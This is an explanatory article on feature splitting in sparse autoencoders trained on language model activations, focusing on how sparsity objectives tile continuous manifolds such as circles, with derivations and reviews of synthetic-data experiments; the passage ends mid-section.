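# Sparse autoencoder feature splitting on continuous manifolds

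## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and curved representations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can name, called features. Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE trained on the same activity finds several narrow features where the smaller one found a single broad feature. Splitting raises a special difficulty for variables that change smoothly. A language model seems to represent some of these, such as the calendar year and the number of characters so far in a line of text, as positions along a curve, and an SAE describes such a curve with a group of features that each cover a short stretch of it. Researchers disagree about whether those features represent anything separately or only divide one continuous representation,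 and about how arbitrary the locations of the cuts are.

### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand long, called the activation vector. This vector can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The numbers are hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron, one number in the list, that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

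Directions represent concepts better than single numbers do. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the length along that direction corresponds to how strongly the concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) writes the activation vector as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. A standard example uses word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The hypothesis covers only how features combine into the activation vector. The computation that detects a feature in the text, such as royalty, can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

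A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model very likely represents more than $d$ concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can do this by giving each concept a direction that is only almost perpendicular to the others, since high-dimensional spaces have far more of these. The concepts then interfere slightly, so when one is present, the readings for others move a little off zero. This does little harm if each concept is rare, because few are present together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, at oblique angles.

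### How a sparse autoencoder works

If both hypotheses hold, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, and the task is to recover the stock from the sums. An SAE attempts this in two steps, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out as follows (with slightly simplified symbols here). For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one activation for each unit $i$ of the SAE:

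$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The unit therefore stays silent unless $x$ points far enough along $w_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each active unit, scaled by its activation, along with a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

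Many papers call these units "features", but "feature" can also mean whatever the language model itself represents. Whether the two coincide is disputed, so "latent" is the safer name for a unit of the SAE. The number of latents, $F$, is the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over a great many activation vectors:

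$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which adds up the activations and so pushes most of them to zero. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. TopK, a common alternative, needs no such penalty because the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero. This lets the researcher directly fix the number of active latents, called L0.

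Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

A low loss shows that an SAE can write activation vectors accurately as sums of few terms. The loss doesn't measure meaning, however, so a low value doesn't show that the network itself uses those terms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data.

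### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues found feature splitting when they trained SAEs of many sizes on a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The SAEs had from 512 to 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors. Their best-known example is base64, a format that writes arbitrary computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, active on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

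The three latents differed in ways the researchers could interpret. One fired mostly on letters within base64 strings and another mostly on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to another digit. The researchers attributed this to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that the next character is not a digit. The third latent fired on base64 strings that decode to readable text, which the researchers worked out only after noticing its strong response to a token that encodes six spaces in a row.

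A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose behaved similarly. In the smallest dictionary it raised the probability of generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries had separate latents for "the" in machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and for "the" in abstract algebra, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents could both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the refinement did not form a neat tree.

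### Finer features or manufactured combinations

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features" that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return. On their account, these features often come in clusters of close relatives, which the model represents with similar directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it returns broader ones that cover the same features. A larger dictionary separates them more finely. If this is right, researchers need not worry much about choosing the right dictionary size, because a smaller dictionary simply gives a coarser summary of the same features.

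Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, took the opposite view, that the narrow latents are combinations of simpler features and that pressure for sparsity produces them. He considered a network with three features, in which features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each feature, as an investigator would want. It could also learn one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, and leave out feature 3. This second dictionary needs only one active latent instead of two when features 1 and 2 occur together. If their directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1, the L1 penalty drops from 2 to about 1.41, the length of the combined vector. However, the second dictionary makes a reconstruction error whenever feature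 3 occurs. If feature 3 is rare enough and $\lambda$ is high enough, the second dictionary still has the lower loss, even though it contains a combination and misses a real feature.

Extra latents do not necessarily fix this. A fourth latent might represent feature 3, but if features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, it might equally represent another mixture of the two. Till applied the same argument to the word "the". In this example, the network has one feature for the word, one for mathematical prose, and one each for topology and abstract algebra. A narrow dictionary would contain the combination of "the" with mathematics, and a wider one would have room for the rarer combinations of "the" with mathematics and either topology or algebra. The latents become more specific as the dictionary grows, as Bricken and colleagues saw, although the network's own features do not change.

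The 2023 observations fit either account. Split latents have similar decoder directions, as expected whether the network packs related features together or several combinations share an ingredient. Till proposed adding a loss penalty on decoder directions that are not perpendicular, to see whether reconstruction suffers. A reader of his post quickly tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 17 active latents before and 18 after. A dictionary trained to have more widely spread directions therefore describes the activity almost as well. This somewhat supports Till's account, but a single rough experiment cannot settle which dictionary is closer to what the network does.

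Later work further supports his mechanism. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found latents that seem to represent one concept but fail to fire in some cases where they should, and traced the failure to optimizing for sparsity when features occur together. The problem is not limited to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK, mix correlated features when the number of active latents is set too low, and that it is too low in most commonly used SAEs.

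Even if the puzzling base64 latent is a compound of "base64" and "encodes readable text", the network still distinguishes strings that encode readable text from strings that do not, and the larger dictionary revealed this distinction.

Both accounts also depend on the network having a definite list of features that a good enough method could find. A reader argued in another comment on Till's post that an SAE with endless latents and data could devote one latent to every possible activation vector. Its reconstruction and sparsity would then be perfect, but it would throw away all structure in the data. Till agreed with most of this, but questioned whether the result would be perfect, since latents would also fire for neighbouring vectors. Bricken and colleagues had themselves noted that there may be no definite list, because some features might be manifolds, continuous families that no finite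 set of one-dimensional features uniquely describes. They suggested in passing that this might be why the splitting went on.

### Rays and curves

The days of the week are the standard example of a curved representation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the activation vectors for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The position around the circle identifies the day, and no single direction represents "day of the week".

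Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual statement of the linear representation hypothesis conflates two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second, which he thought much more important, is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: when two are present their vectors add, and when a feature is present more intensely its vector gets longer. A circle can satisfy the second claim without satisfying the first.

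He contrasts a ray with a curve and all its scalings. An ordinary one-dimensional feature is a ray, a half-line from the origin, and only the vector's distance along it can vary. A multidimensional feature is formed by scaling every point on a curve inward and outward, so that each point traces a ray and the rays together form a surface. A circle centred on the origin gives a flat disc, and a circle in a plane that misses the origin gives a cone. Moving along a ray changes the feature's intensity, while moving around the circle changes what the vector represents, for example from Tuesday to Wednesday. Researchers in this field loosely use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional set of activation vectors along which some variable changes smoothly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as the special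 case in which every manifold is a ray. It also concedes that the word "manifold" is "partly hope", because nobody has established that real activation vectors meet the strict geometrical definition.

Each ray in the surface has a fixed meaning and could be called a feature. But these rays "aren't privileged", as Olah put it. Infinitely many others lie between any two, and each could equally be called a feature. An SAE has a finite number of latents, so it can't have one for every ray. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes latents "tiling" a circle, each active on one arc.

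This account assumes that the points between the familiar ones on a curve are meaningful. Olah suggested testing whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, that favours a continuous representation over a set of separate ones. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) casts doubt on continuity for weekdays, and argues that the days behave more like seven discrete states that happen to sit in a circle. If this is right, an SAE with exactly seven weekday latents would not have split a continuous manifold into pieces. The circle is still a useful illustration of a manifold, but each supposed curve needs its own evidence of continuity.

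### What the pieces could be

Character counts give a better example of the problem, because a count has many neighbouring values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, tracks the length of a line of text. The study used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads and rebuilds several layers at once. One of its latents seemed to fire when the line was between 35 and 55 characters long, and another between 45 and 65. It is unclear what the latent for 35 to 55 represents.

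A latent might have content of its own, meaning that it represents something about the line, correctly or incorrectly, regardless of what the other latents do. The content would be something like "between 35 and 55 characters so far". This extends the conjecture about finer true features to a curve, where it faces a difficulty that did not arise with base64. Letters and digits are distinct in the text itself, but nothing in the text separates the range 35 to 55 from 38 to 58. Finding the same ranges in other dictionaries would support the idea of separate contents, but Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs in general do not yield a canonical set of units. The idea also requires a theory of what gives any internal state its content, on which philosophers disagree.

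The latents might instead be only local coordinates. A count of 50 activates both of the latents just described, and their relative activations place the vector on the curve. On this view, only the position on the curve would represent anything about the line, and a single latent would have no meaning on its own. Gurnee and colleagues lean toward this view when they call the latents "approximate local coordinates". They also say that the latents tile the manifold "in a canonical way", but this doesn't require each latent to have its own meaning. The shape of the curve and the form of the loss could cause the latents to divide the curve in the same places every time, even if no latent meant anything by itself.

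A latent might also carry a variable besides position on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues mention that some of the splitting they saw in dictionaries of different sizes was related to the document's line width, the length at which its lines break. Two latents could then cover the same range of character counts but fire on documents of different line widths. Such a split resembles the division of base64 into letters and digits, and it does not shorten the stretch of curve that each latent covers. One would detect it by holding the character count fixed while changing the line width.

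## Theory: why a sparsity objective cuts a circle into pieces

A circle is simple enough that we can calculate how the SAE loss changes as the dictionary grows. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from a trained network. It assumes that the data contain only the circle and that the encoder always finds the best activations for the available decoder directions.

### One active latent per vector

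Suppose the activation vectors spread evenly over a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and the SAE has $n$ decoder directions of length 1, evenly spaced around it. Suppose also that only one latent may be active for each vector. The best choice is the latent whose direction is nearest. If the angle between the vector and that direction is $\varphi$, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. Each latent covers an arc that extends $\pi/n$ to either side of its direction, and averaging the error over the arc gives

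$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

The error is about 0.18 for four latents, 0.064 for seven, 0.023 for twelve and 0.006 for twenty-four. For large $n$ it is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling the number of latents cuts it to about a quarter. The error falls smoothly as $n$ grows, and no number of latents stands out. Seven latents would divide the circle into seven arcs of about 51° even if the circle represented something without seven natural parts, such as hue.

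This problem is closely related to quantization, the choice of $n$ fixed points to represent a continuous distribution. *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (2018) proves that the smallest possible error for a unit circle is $1 - (n^2/\pi^2)\sin^2(\pi/n)$. For four points this is 0.189. The SAE's error is slightly lower, at 0.182, because it can also scale each direction. The difference shrinks as $n$ grows. An SAE with one active latent per vector therefore does little more than replace the circle with a list of points.

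Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged. Quantization has the same symmetry. *Optimal Quantization on Spherical Surfaces* (2025) shows that the best $n$ points on a circle are evenly spaced and unique only up to rotation. The loss determines the spacing of the cuts but not their positions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equivalent tilings like these are one reason SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different latents.

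This freedom depends on the symmetry of the circle. On a circular arc with two ends, the error from a piece of width $w$ is proportional to $w - \sin w$. Because this grows faster than $w$, equal pieces are best, and there is only one way to cut an arc into $n$ equal pieces. A line of text has a beginning, so a curve for character count has an end where the count is zero. This could help explain why Gurnee and colleagues described the tiling of that curve as canonical. Unevenly distributed data would also make some positions better than others. The curve doesn't determine the number of pieces in either case.

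### Two active latents and the L1 penalty

If two latents may be active at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly. Every vector on the circle lies between two neighbouring directions, so it can be written as a positive combination of them. A TopK SAE with $k=2$ that only had to represent the circle would not reconstruct it any better with a fourth latent.

An L1 penalty changes this, because the combination costs more when the two directions are far apart. Their sideways parts cancel in the reconstruction, but the penalty still counts both activations in full. For a vector at angle $\psi$ from the line midway between its two neighbours, the activations add up to $\cos\psi/\cos(\pi/n)$. The average over the circle is

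$$A(n) = \frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n},$$

which falls towards 1, the length of the vector itself.

| Latents on the circle | Mean squared error, one active latent | Mean summed activation, two active latents and exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0.023 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

The right-hand column shows why an SAE might keep splitting a circle that it can already reconstruct perfectly, but the incentive is weak. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and vectors of squared length 1, going from seven latents to twenty-four lowers the loss by about 0.007. The seventeen extra latents might lower the loss more if they represented something else, even something fairly rare.

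### Seven points instead of a circle

Now suppose that the vectors lie at only seven evenly spaced points on the circle. Seven latents, each pointing at one of them, reconstruct the data exactly, with one active latent and a summed activation of 1 per vector. An eighth latent would not lower the loss. The data determine the seven directions, so rotating them would raise the loss. The boundaries between receptive fields can still move, but only within the gaps between the points.

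*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) generalizes this contrast to dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty and non-negative activations. As in Till's example, one latent pointing straight at a vector needs less total activation than two combined, so with unlimited latents each vector can have its own. Vectors on the same ray from the decoder's constant $b$ can share a latent, since they differ only in how strongly they activate it. The number of latents the best dictionary needs therefore depends on the number of rays, which is seven for seven points and infinite for a continuous circle.

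Dorrell also derives a test for when splitting stops. If the penalty is $2\lambda$ times the summed activation, no new latent can lower the loss once every vector's reconstruction error has length $\lambda$ or less. The seven points pass this test with seven latents. On the continuous circle with $n$ latents, a vector halfway between two neighbouring directions has an error of length $\lambda/\cos(\pi/n)$. This exceeds $\lambda$ for every finite $n$, by 11% with seven latents and by 0.9% with twenty-four. The conference abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reports that splitting can stop, while the full paper says that it continues indefinitely. Both can be correct, because the outcome depends on whether the data lie on finitely many rays.

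One way to test the claim by Gupta and colleagues that the days of the week are seven discrete states is to measure how much each extra weekday latent helps. The benefit should drop sharply after the seventh latent if they are right, and shrink gradually if the circle is continuous. Even with discrete states, the drop would not be perfectly sharp in a real model, because other words in the sentence scatter each day's vectors into a small cloud, which contains many rays.

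Another of Dorrell's results explains why a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with narrow ones instead of keeping both. In an optimal dictionary, no latent can be active only when another latent is. Having latents for both "twentieth century" and "the 1950s" would break this rule, since every year in the 1950s is in the twentieth century, but having a separate latent for each decade would not. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke the rule on the kind of text used in training. A large dictionary may therefore lack a latent for the whole century even if the network represents the century as a unit.

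### Competition for latents

A real dictionary has to divide its latents among a great many features. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and the SAE assigns it $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss $L_i(n_i)$ whenever the feature is present. The best dictionary of size $N$ minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

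If every feature is discrete, like one of the seven points, a single latent represents it completely. The SAE then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and a larger dictionary always finds more features.

A manifold differs because it can go on using additional latents. In the main version of the model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents bring slow but lasting improvement. At the optimum, one more latent would lower the expected loss equally wherever it went. This gives

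$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

The result depends on which exponent is larger. If $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges, so the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes. The number of features found then grows only as

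$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger represents only about five times as many features. In a very large dictionary, about a third of the latents represent the most common feature.

Michaud and colleagues also solved the allocation problem numerically, without training an SAE, for a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a simulated dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the one manifold. A $\beta$ of about 0.05 would produce this balance. If the manifold has frequency 1, its 97-millionth latent lowers the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, roughly the same as a first latent for the 3-millionth feature.

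The model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Under these assumptions, the loss separates into one term per feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate these assumptions. Latents absorb parts of other features, and a network in superposition cannot keep all its subspaces perpendicular.

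They also leave open whether $\beta$ is below $\alpha$ in real SAEs, because nobody knows either exponent. They tentatively estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. This estimate looks doubtful because the measured frequencies fall with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. In their model that exponent is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. A second rough estimate, from the rate at which language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ at 0.07 to 0.34.

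In the circle calculation, both columns of the table approach their limits as $n^{-2}$, so $\beta$ is about 2 for an evenly covered circle, well above any of the estimates of $\alpha$. A similar argument gives an exponent of about $2/D$ for a $D$-dimensional manifold, since the same number of latents must cover more directions of variation. By this estimate, a single smooth curve could use dozens of latents but would not absorb most of a dictionary. Manifolds with many dimensions could more plausibly do so. Michaud and colleagues were unsure about curves that ripple through many dimensions, which an SAE might need many more latents to cover. They also found that tiling stopped early in toy SAEs when the data varied in intensity as well as position, which they consider the best argument against runaway tiling.

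### Dimension and curvature

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of geometry in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They measured how quickly reconstruction improved with dictionary size at each layer. They compared this rate with four summaries of the geometry of the layer's activation vectors, including the number of dimensions in which the vectors vary locally and how sharply the surface they form bends. The geometry predicted the rate at layers left out of the fit, which layer depth alone did not do reliably.

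Dimension and curvature tend to change together from layer to layer, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied the two separately. Dimension governed how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, as the $2/D$ argument suggests, while curvature governed the error that remained at the largest size tested. These measurements describe all the activity in a layer at once, so they cannot show how many latents an SAE assigns to any one curve.

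The conference abstract of *The Geometric Wall* says that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold must leave some error, however large the dictionary. The full paper correctly says only that it can. A circle is curved, but three dictionary directions can reconstruct it exactly with two latents active at a time, because the circle lies in a plane. A curve leaves an error when it bends through more dimensions than there are active latents.

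### When a few latents could describe the whole curve

An SAE could in principle avoid tiling by describing the whole manifold with one small group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. An SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed set of latents $S^*$, no larger than the dimension of the subspace that contains the manifold, such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S^*} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

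The same few latents have to reconstruct every point, with only their activations changing. For a circle, they would include two that act as horizontal and vertical coordinates, and neither would represent a particular stretch of the curve.

Their subspace-recovery theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose the manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace and some $k$ decoder directions span exactly that subspace. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, and suppose that

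$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the SAE also reconstructs every point of the manifold with error at most $\delta$, an idealized sparse decoder with the same dictionary captures the manifold to a precision proportional to $\delta$.

These conditions are hard to meet. For a circle, $k$ is 2, so $\mu$ must be below 1/3 and every two directions in the dictionary must be at least 70° apart, including those of latents unrelated to the circle. A single pair of directions closer than that violates the condition, and feature splitting typically produces such pairs. The theorem also assumes that $k$ suitable directions exist and does not show that training would find them.

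The idealized decoder is also more flexible than an SAE because it uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects directions one at a time and can give them negative coefficients. SAE activations cannot be negative, so two latents cannot cover a circle centred on the origin. Three evenly spaced latents can, but the cosines between them have an absolute value of 1/2, which exceeds the limit. Two latents would be enough if the constant $b$ were shifted, but both would be active at almost every point, and the L1 penalty would be higher.

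Even with negative coefficients, capture would not minimize an L1 penalty. Two perpendicular latents with signed coefficients are equivalent to the four-latent dictionary in the table, which has a mean summed activation of 1.27. Using twenty-four latents reduces this to 1.006. Given enough latents, an L1 penalty therefore favors tiling a circle even when the SAE could have captured it. With more latents than the subspace has dimensions, different latents can also cover different regions of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish clean partitions, in which distant points activate almost entirely different latents, from dilution, in which many overlapping latents are active and no small group is enough.

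### The geometry built into the encoder

The calculations so far have mostly ignored the encoder, which restricts the shape of the pieces in a trained SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses this restriction using each latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors for which the latent is active. The paper argues that a single latent can isolate a concept only if the concept occupies a region that matches a receptive field the encoder can form.

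In a ReLU SAE, each latent's receptive field is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true in a JumpReLU SAE, where each latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. The boundary cuts a single arc from a circle, so these SAEs can tile a circle of fixed radius. If the radius varies, the same boundary cuts arcs of different widths. For example, a latent active within 30° of its direction at radius 1 is active within about 64° at radius 2 and never active at radius 0.5. This may be why the toy SAEs of Michaud and colleagues stopped tiling when the data varied in intensity.

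A ReLU encoder also cannot compute most of the activations assumed in the right-hand column of the table. Except when $n=4$, the ideal activation has a sharp corner where the vector points along the latent's direction, but a weighted sum followed by a ReLU is smooth there. A trained SAE with a ReLU encoder will therefore not match the table exactly.

In a TopK SAE, a latent is active when its input is among the $k$ largest. If the encoder offsets are zero, making a vector longer multiplies every input by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the arcs keep the same angular width at every radius. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle, but using it assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions, because it activates $k$ latents for every vector.

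They tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a cluster perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the others. On a cluster nearer the origin that no straight line could separate, their F1 score, which measures detection accuracy from 0 to 1, was at most about 0.5. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions. The experiments used mutually exclusive clusters, so they support the claims about receptive fields but do not measure how an SAE divides a curve.

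Hindupur and colleagues also propose SpaDE, an SAE whose latents correspond to points in activation space instead of directions. Each latent's activation depends on the distance between its point and the input vector, and the activations always add up to 1. Such latents could mark places along a curve directly, but Bhalla and colleagues show why this fails when a vector is the sum of points on several manifolds. A vector for "Tuesday in 1987" is the sum of a point on the weekday curve and a point on the year curve. A learned point close to this sum represents the combination and is not close to a point on either curve alone, so the SAE tiles the combinations instead of the separate curves. Covering every combination of seven weekdays and a hundred years takes 700 latents, compared with 107 for covering the weekdays and years separately.

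### Limits of reasoning from the loss

Most of these results describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Dorrell's rules about which latents can coexist leave out the encoder, and they are only necessary conditions, so a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal. The allocation model assumes that training reaches the optimum, and the capture theorem starts with a suitable dictionary.

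Even if training always succeeded, the SAE loss could explain why an SAE divides the circle but not whether a given piece matters to the network. The loss depends only on the activation vectors, not on what the network does with them afterwards. Suppose two networks produce the same circle of vectors, but later layers in the first use only the exact angle, while a later layer in the second behaves differently when the vector falls within a particular arc. That arc has a role of its own only in the second network, yet every dictionary has the same loss on both. Deciding whether a piece matters therefore requires evidence about the network's later computation.

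## Experiments on artificial data with known curves

The calculations above describe the best possible dictionary for a circle. To see what training produces, researchers choose manifolds, generate vectors from them, train SAEs on these vectors and compare the latents with the known manifolds.

### A single circle or sphere

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1 and show results for 4, 8 and 24 latents. The larger dictionaries tiled the circle more finely, with each latent firing on a shorter arc. The extra latents lowered the loss only slightly, and the loss levelled off after a few dozen latents. This fits the calculation for two active latents, in which 24 latents already bring the summed activation within 1% of its minimum.

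The researchers repeated the experiment on hollow hyperspheres, which extend the circle to more dimensions. On the higher-dimensional ones, the loss kept falling until at least 10,000 latents. In dimensions 6 to 8, it fell roughly as $n^{-0.05}$ as the number of latents $n$ rose from 100 to 10,000, a total drop of about a fifth.

This exponent is far below the $2/D$ estimate, which gives about 0.3 for these spheres. The gap may arise because the loss has a minimum above zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used for the ReLU SAEs, and vectors of length 1, the total loss cannot fall below about 0.0975, its value when one latent points straight at each vector. Near this minimum, the total loss changes little in percentage terms, even if the avoidable part is shrinking quickly. If the researchers fitted the total loss, 0.05 understates $\beta$, and spheres would take fewer latents from rarer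 features than the allocation model predicts with an exponent of 0.05.

### Points that vary in distance from the origin

Every vector in these runs had length 1. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle and sixteen for a sphere in eight dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. The researchers call this arguably their most important observation. They think the SAE learns a set of axes, with one latent for each axis's positive direction and one for its negative direction.

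For a circle, the four activations would be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. This works equally well for vectors of every length, because doubling the vector doubles each activation. Their sum averages $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ times the vector's length, the same as for four latents in the earlier table.

A short calculation suggests why a fifth latent doesn't help. A ReLU latent with an offset of zero is active on exactly half of the circle, whatever the radius. At radius 1 its mean activation is $\lVert w_i\rVert/\pi$, and it contributes $w_i\cdot d_i/4$ to the mean of $x\cdot\hat{x}$, which must equal 1 if the reconstruction is exact. Since each $d_i$ has length 1,

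$$\sum_i w_i\cdot d_i = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert \ge 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{mean summed activation} \ge \frac{4}{\pi}.$$

The four axis latents already reach this minimum, so using more zero-offset latents cannot improve on it. A latent needs a negative offset to respond to a narrower arc, which brings back the problem that the arc's width changes with the vector's length.

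On this explanation, the loss levels off because of the encoder, and further splitting could still reduce it with a different encoder. Dorrell's theory, which leaves the encoder unrestricted, implies that it would, because a ring of points contains infinitely many rays, just as a circle does. Splitting did stop when Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points scattered along the four arms of a cross, which contains only four rays, and only four latents were ever active. An encoder that handled varying length better might therefore keep splitting the ring. TopK is a candidate, because its arcs can keep the same angular width at every radius, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

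The four axes are no less arbitrary than twenty-four tiles, since they too can rotate together without changing the loss.

Michaud and colleagues consider varying vector length more realistic than fixed length. In Olah's account of multidimensional features, a vector's length represents the feature's intensity, and they note that Engels and colleagues saw such variation in practice. Intensity may vary more for some variables than for others. A sentence can be more or less about Tuesday, but a model that breaks lines at a fixed width needs the character count at every token, so the count's intensity may vary less. This might help explain why the crosscoder of Gurnee and colleagues did tile the character-count curve. Michaud and colleagues compared a fixed length only with a fourfold range, so it is unclear how much variation is needed to prevent tiling.

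### Forty-eight manifolds at once

Training an SAE on a single circle involves no trade-off between tiling the circle and representing something else. Bhalla and colleagues built a test with several manifolds present together. They used 48 manifolds, six versions of each of eight types: line segments, circles, flat discs, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral).

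They centred each manifold on the origin, scaled it to the same average size and placed it at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Without the scaling, the SAE would have used most of its capacity on the largest shapes, such as the Swiss rolls. Each test vector was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds. The TopK SAEs had 512 latents, and $k$, the number of active latents per vector, ranged from 3 to 25.

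To measure capture, they calculated a restricted $R^2$ for each manifold:

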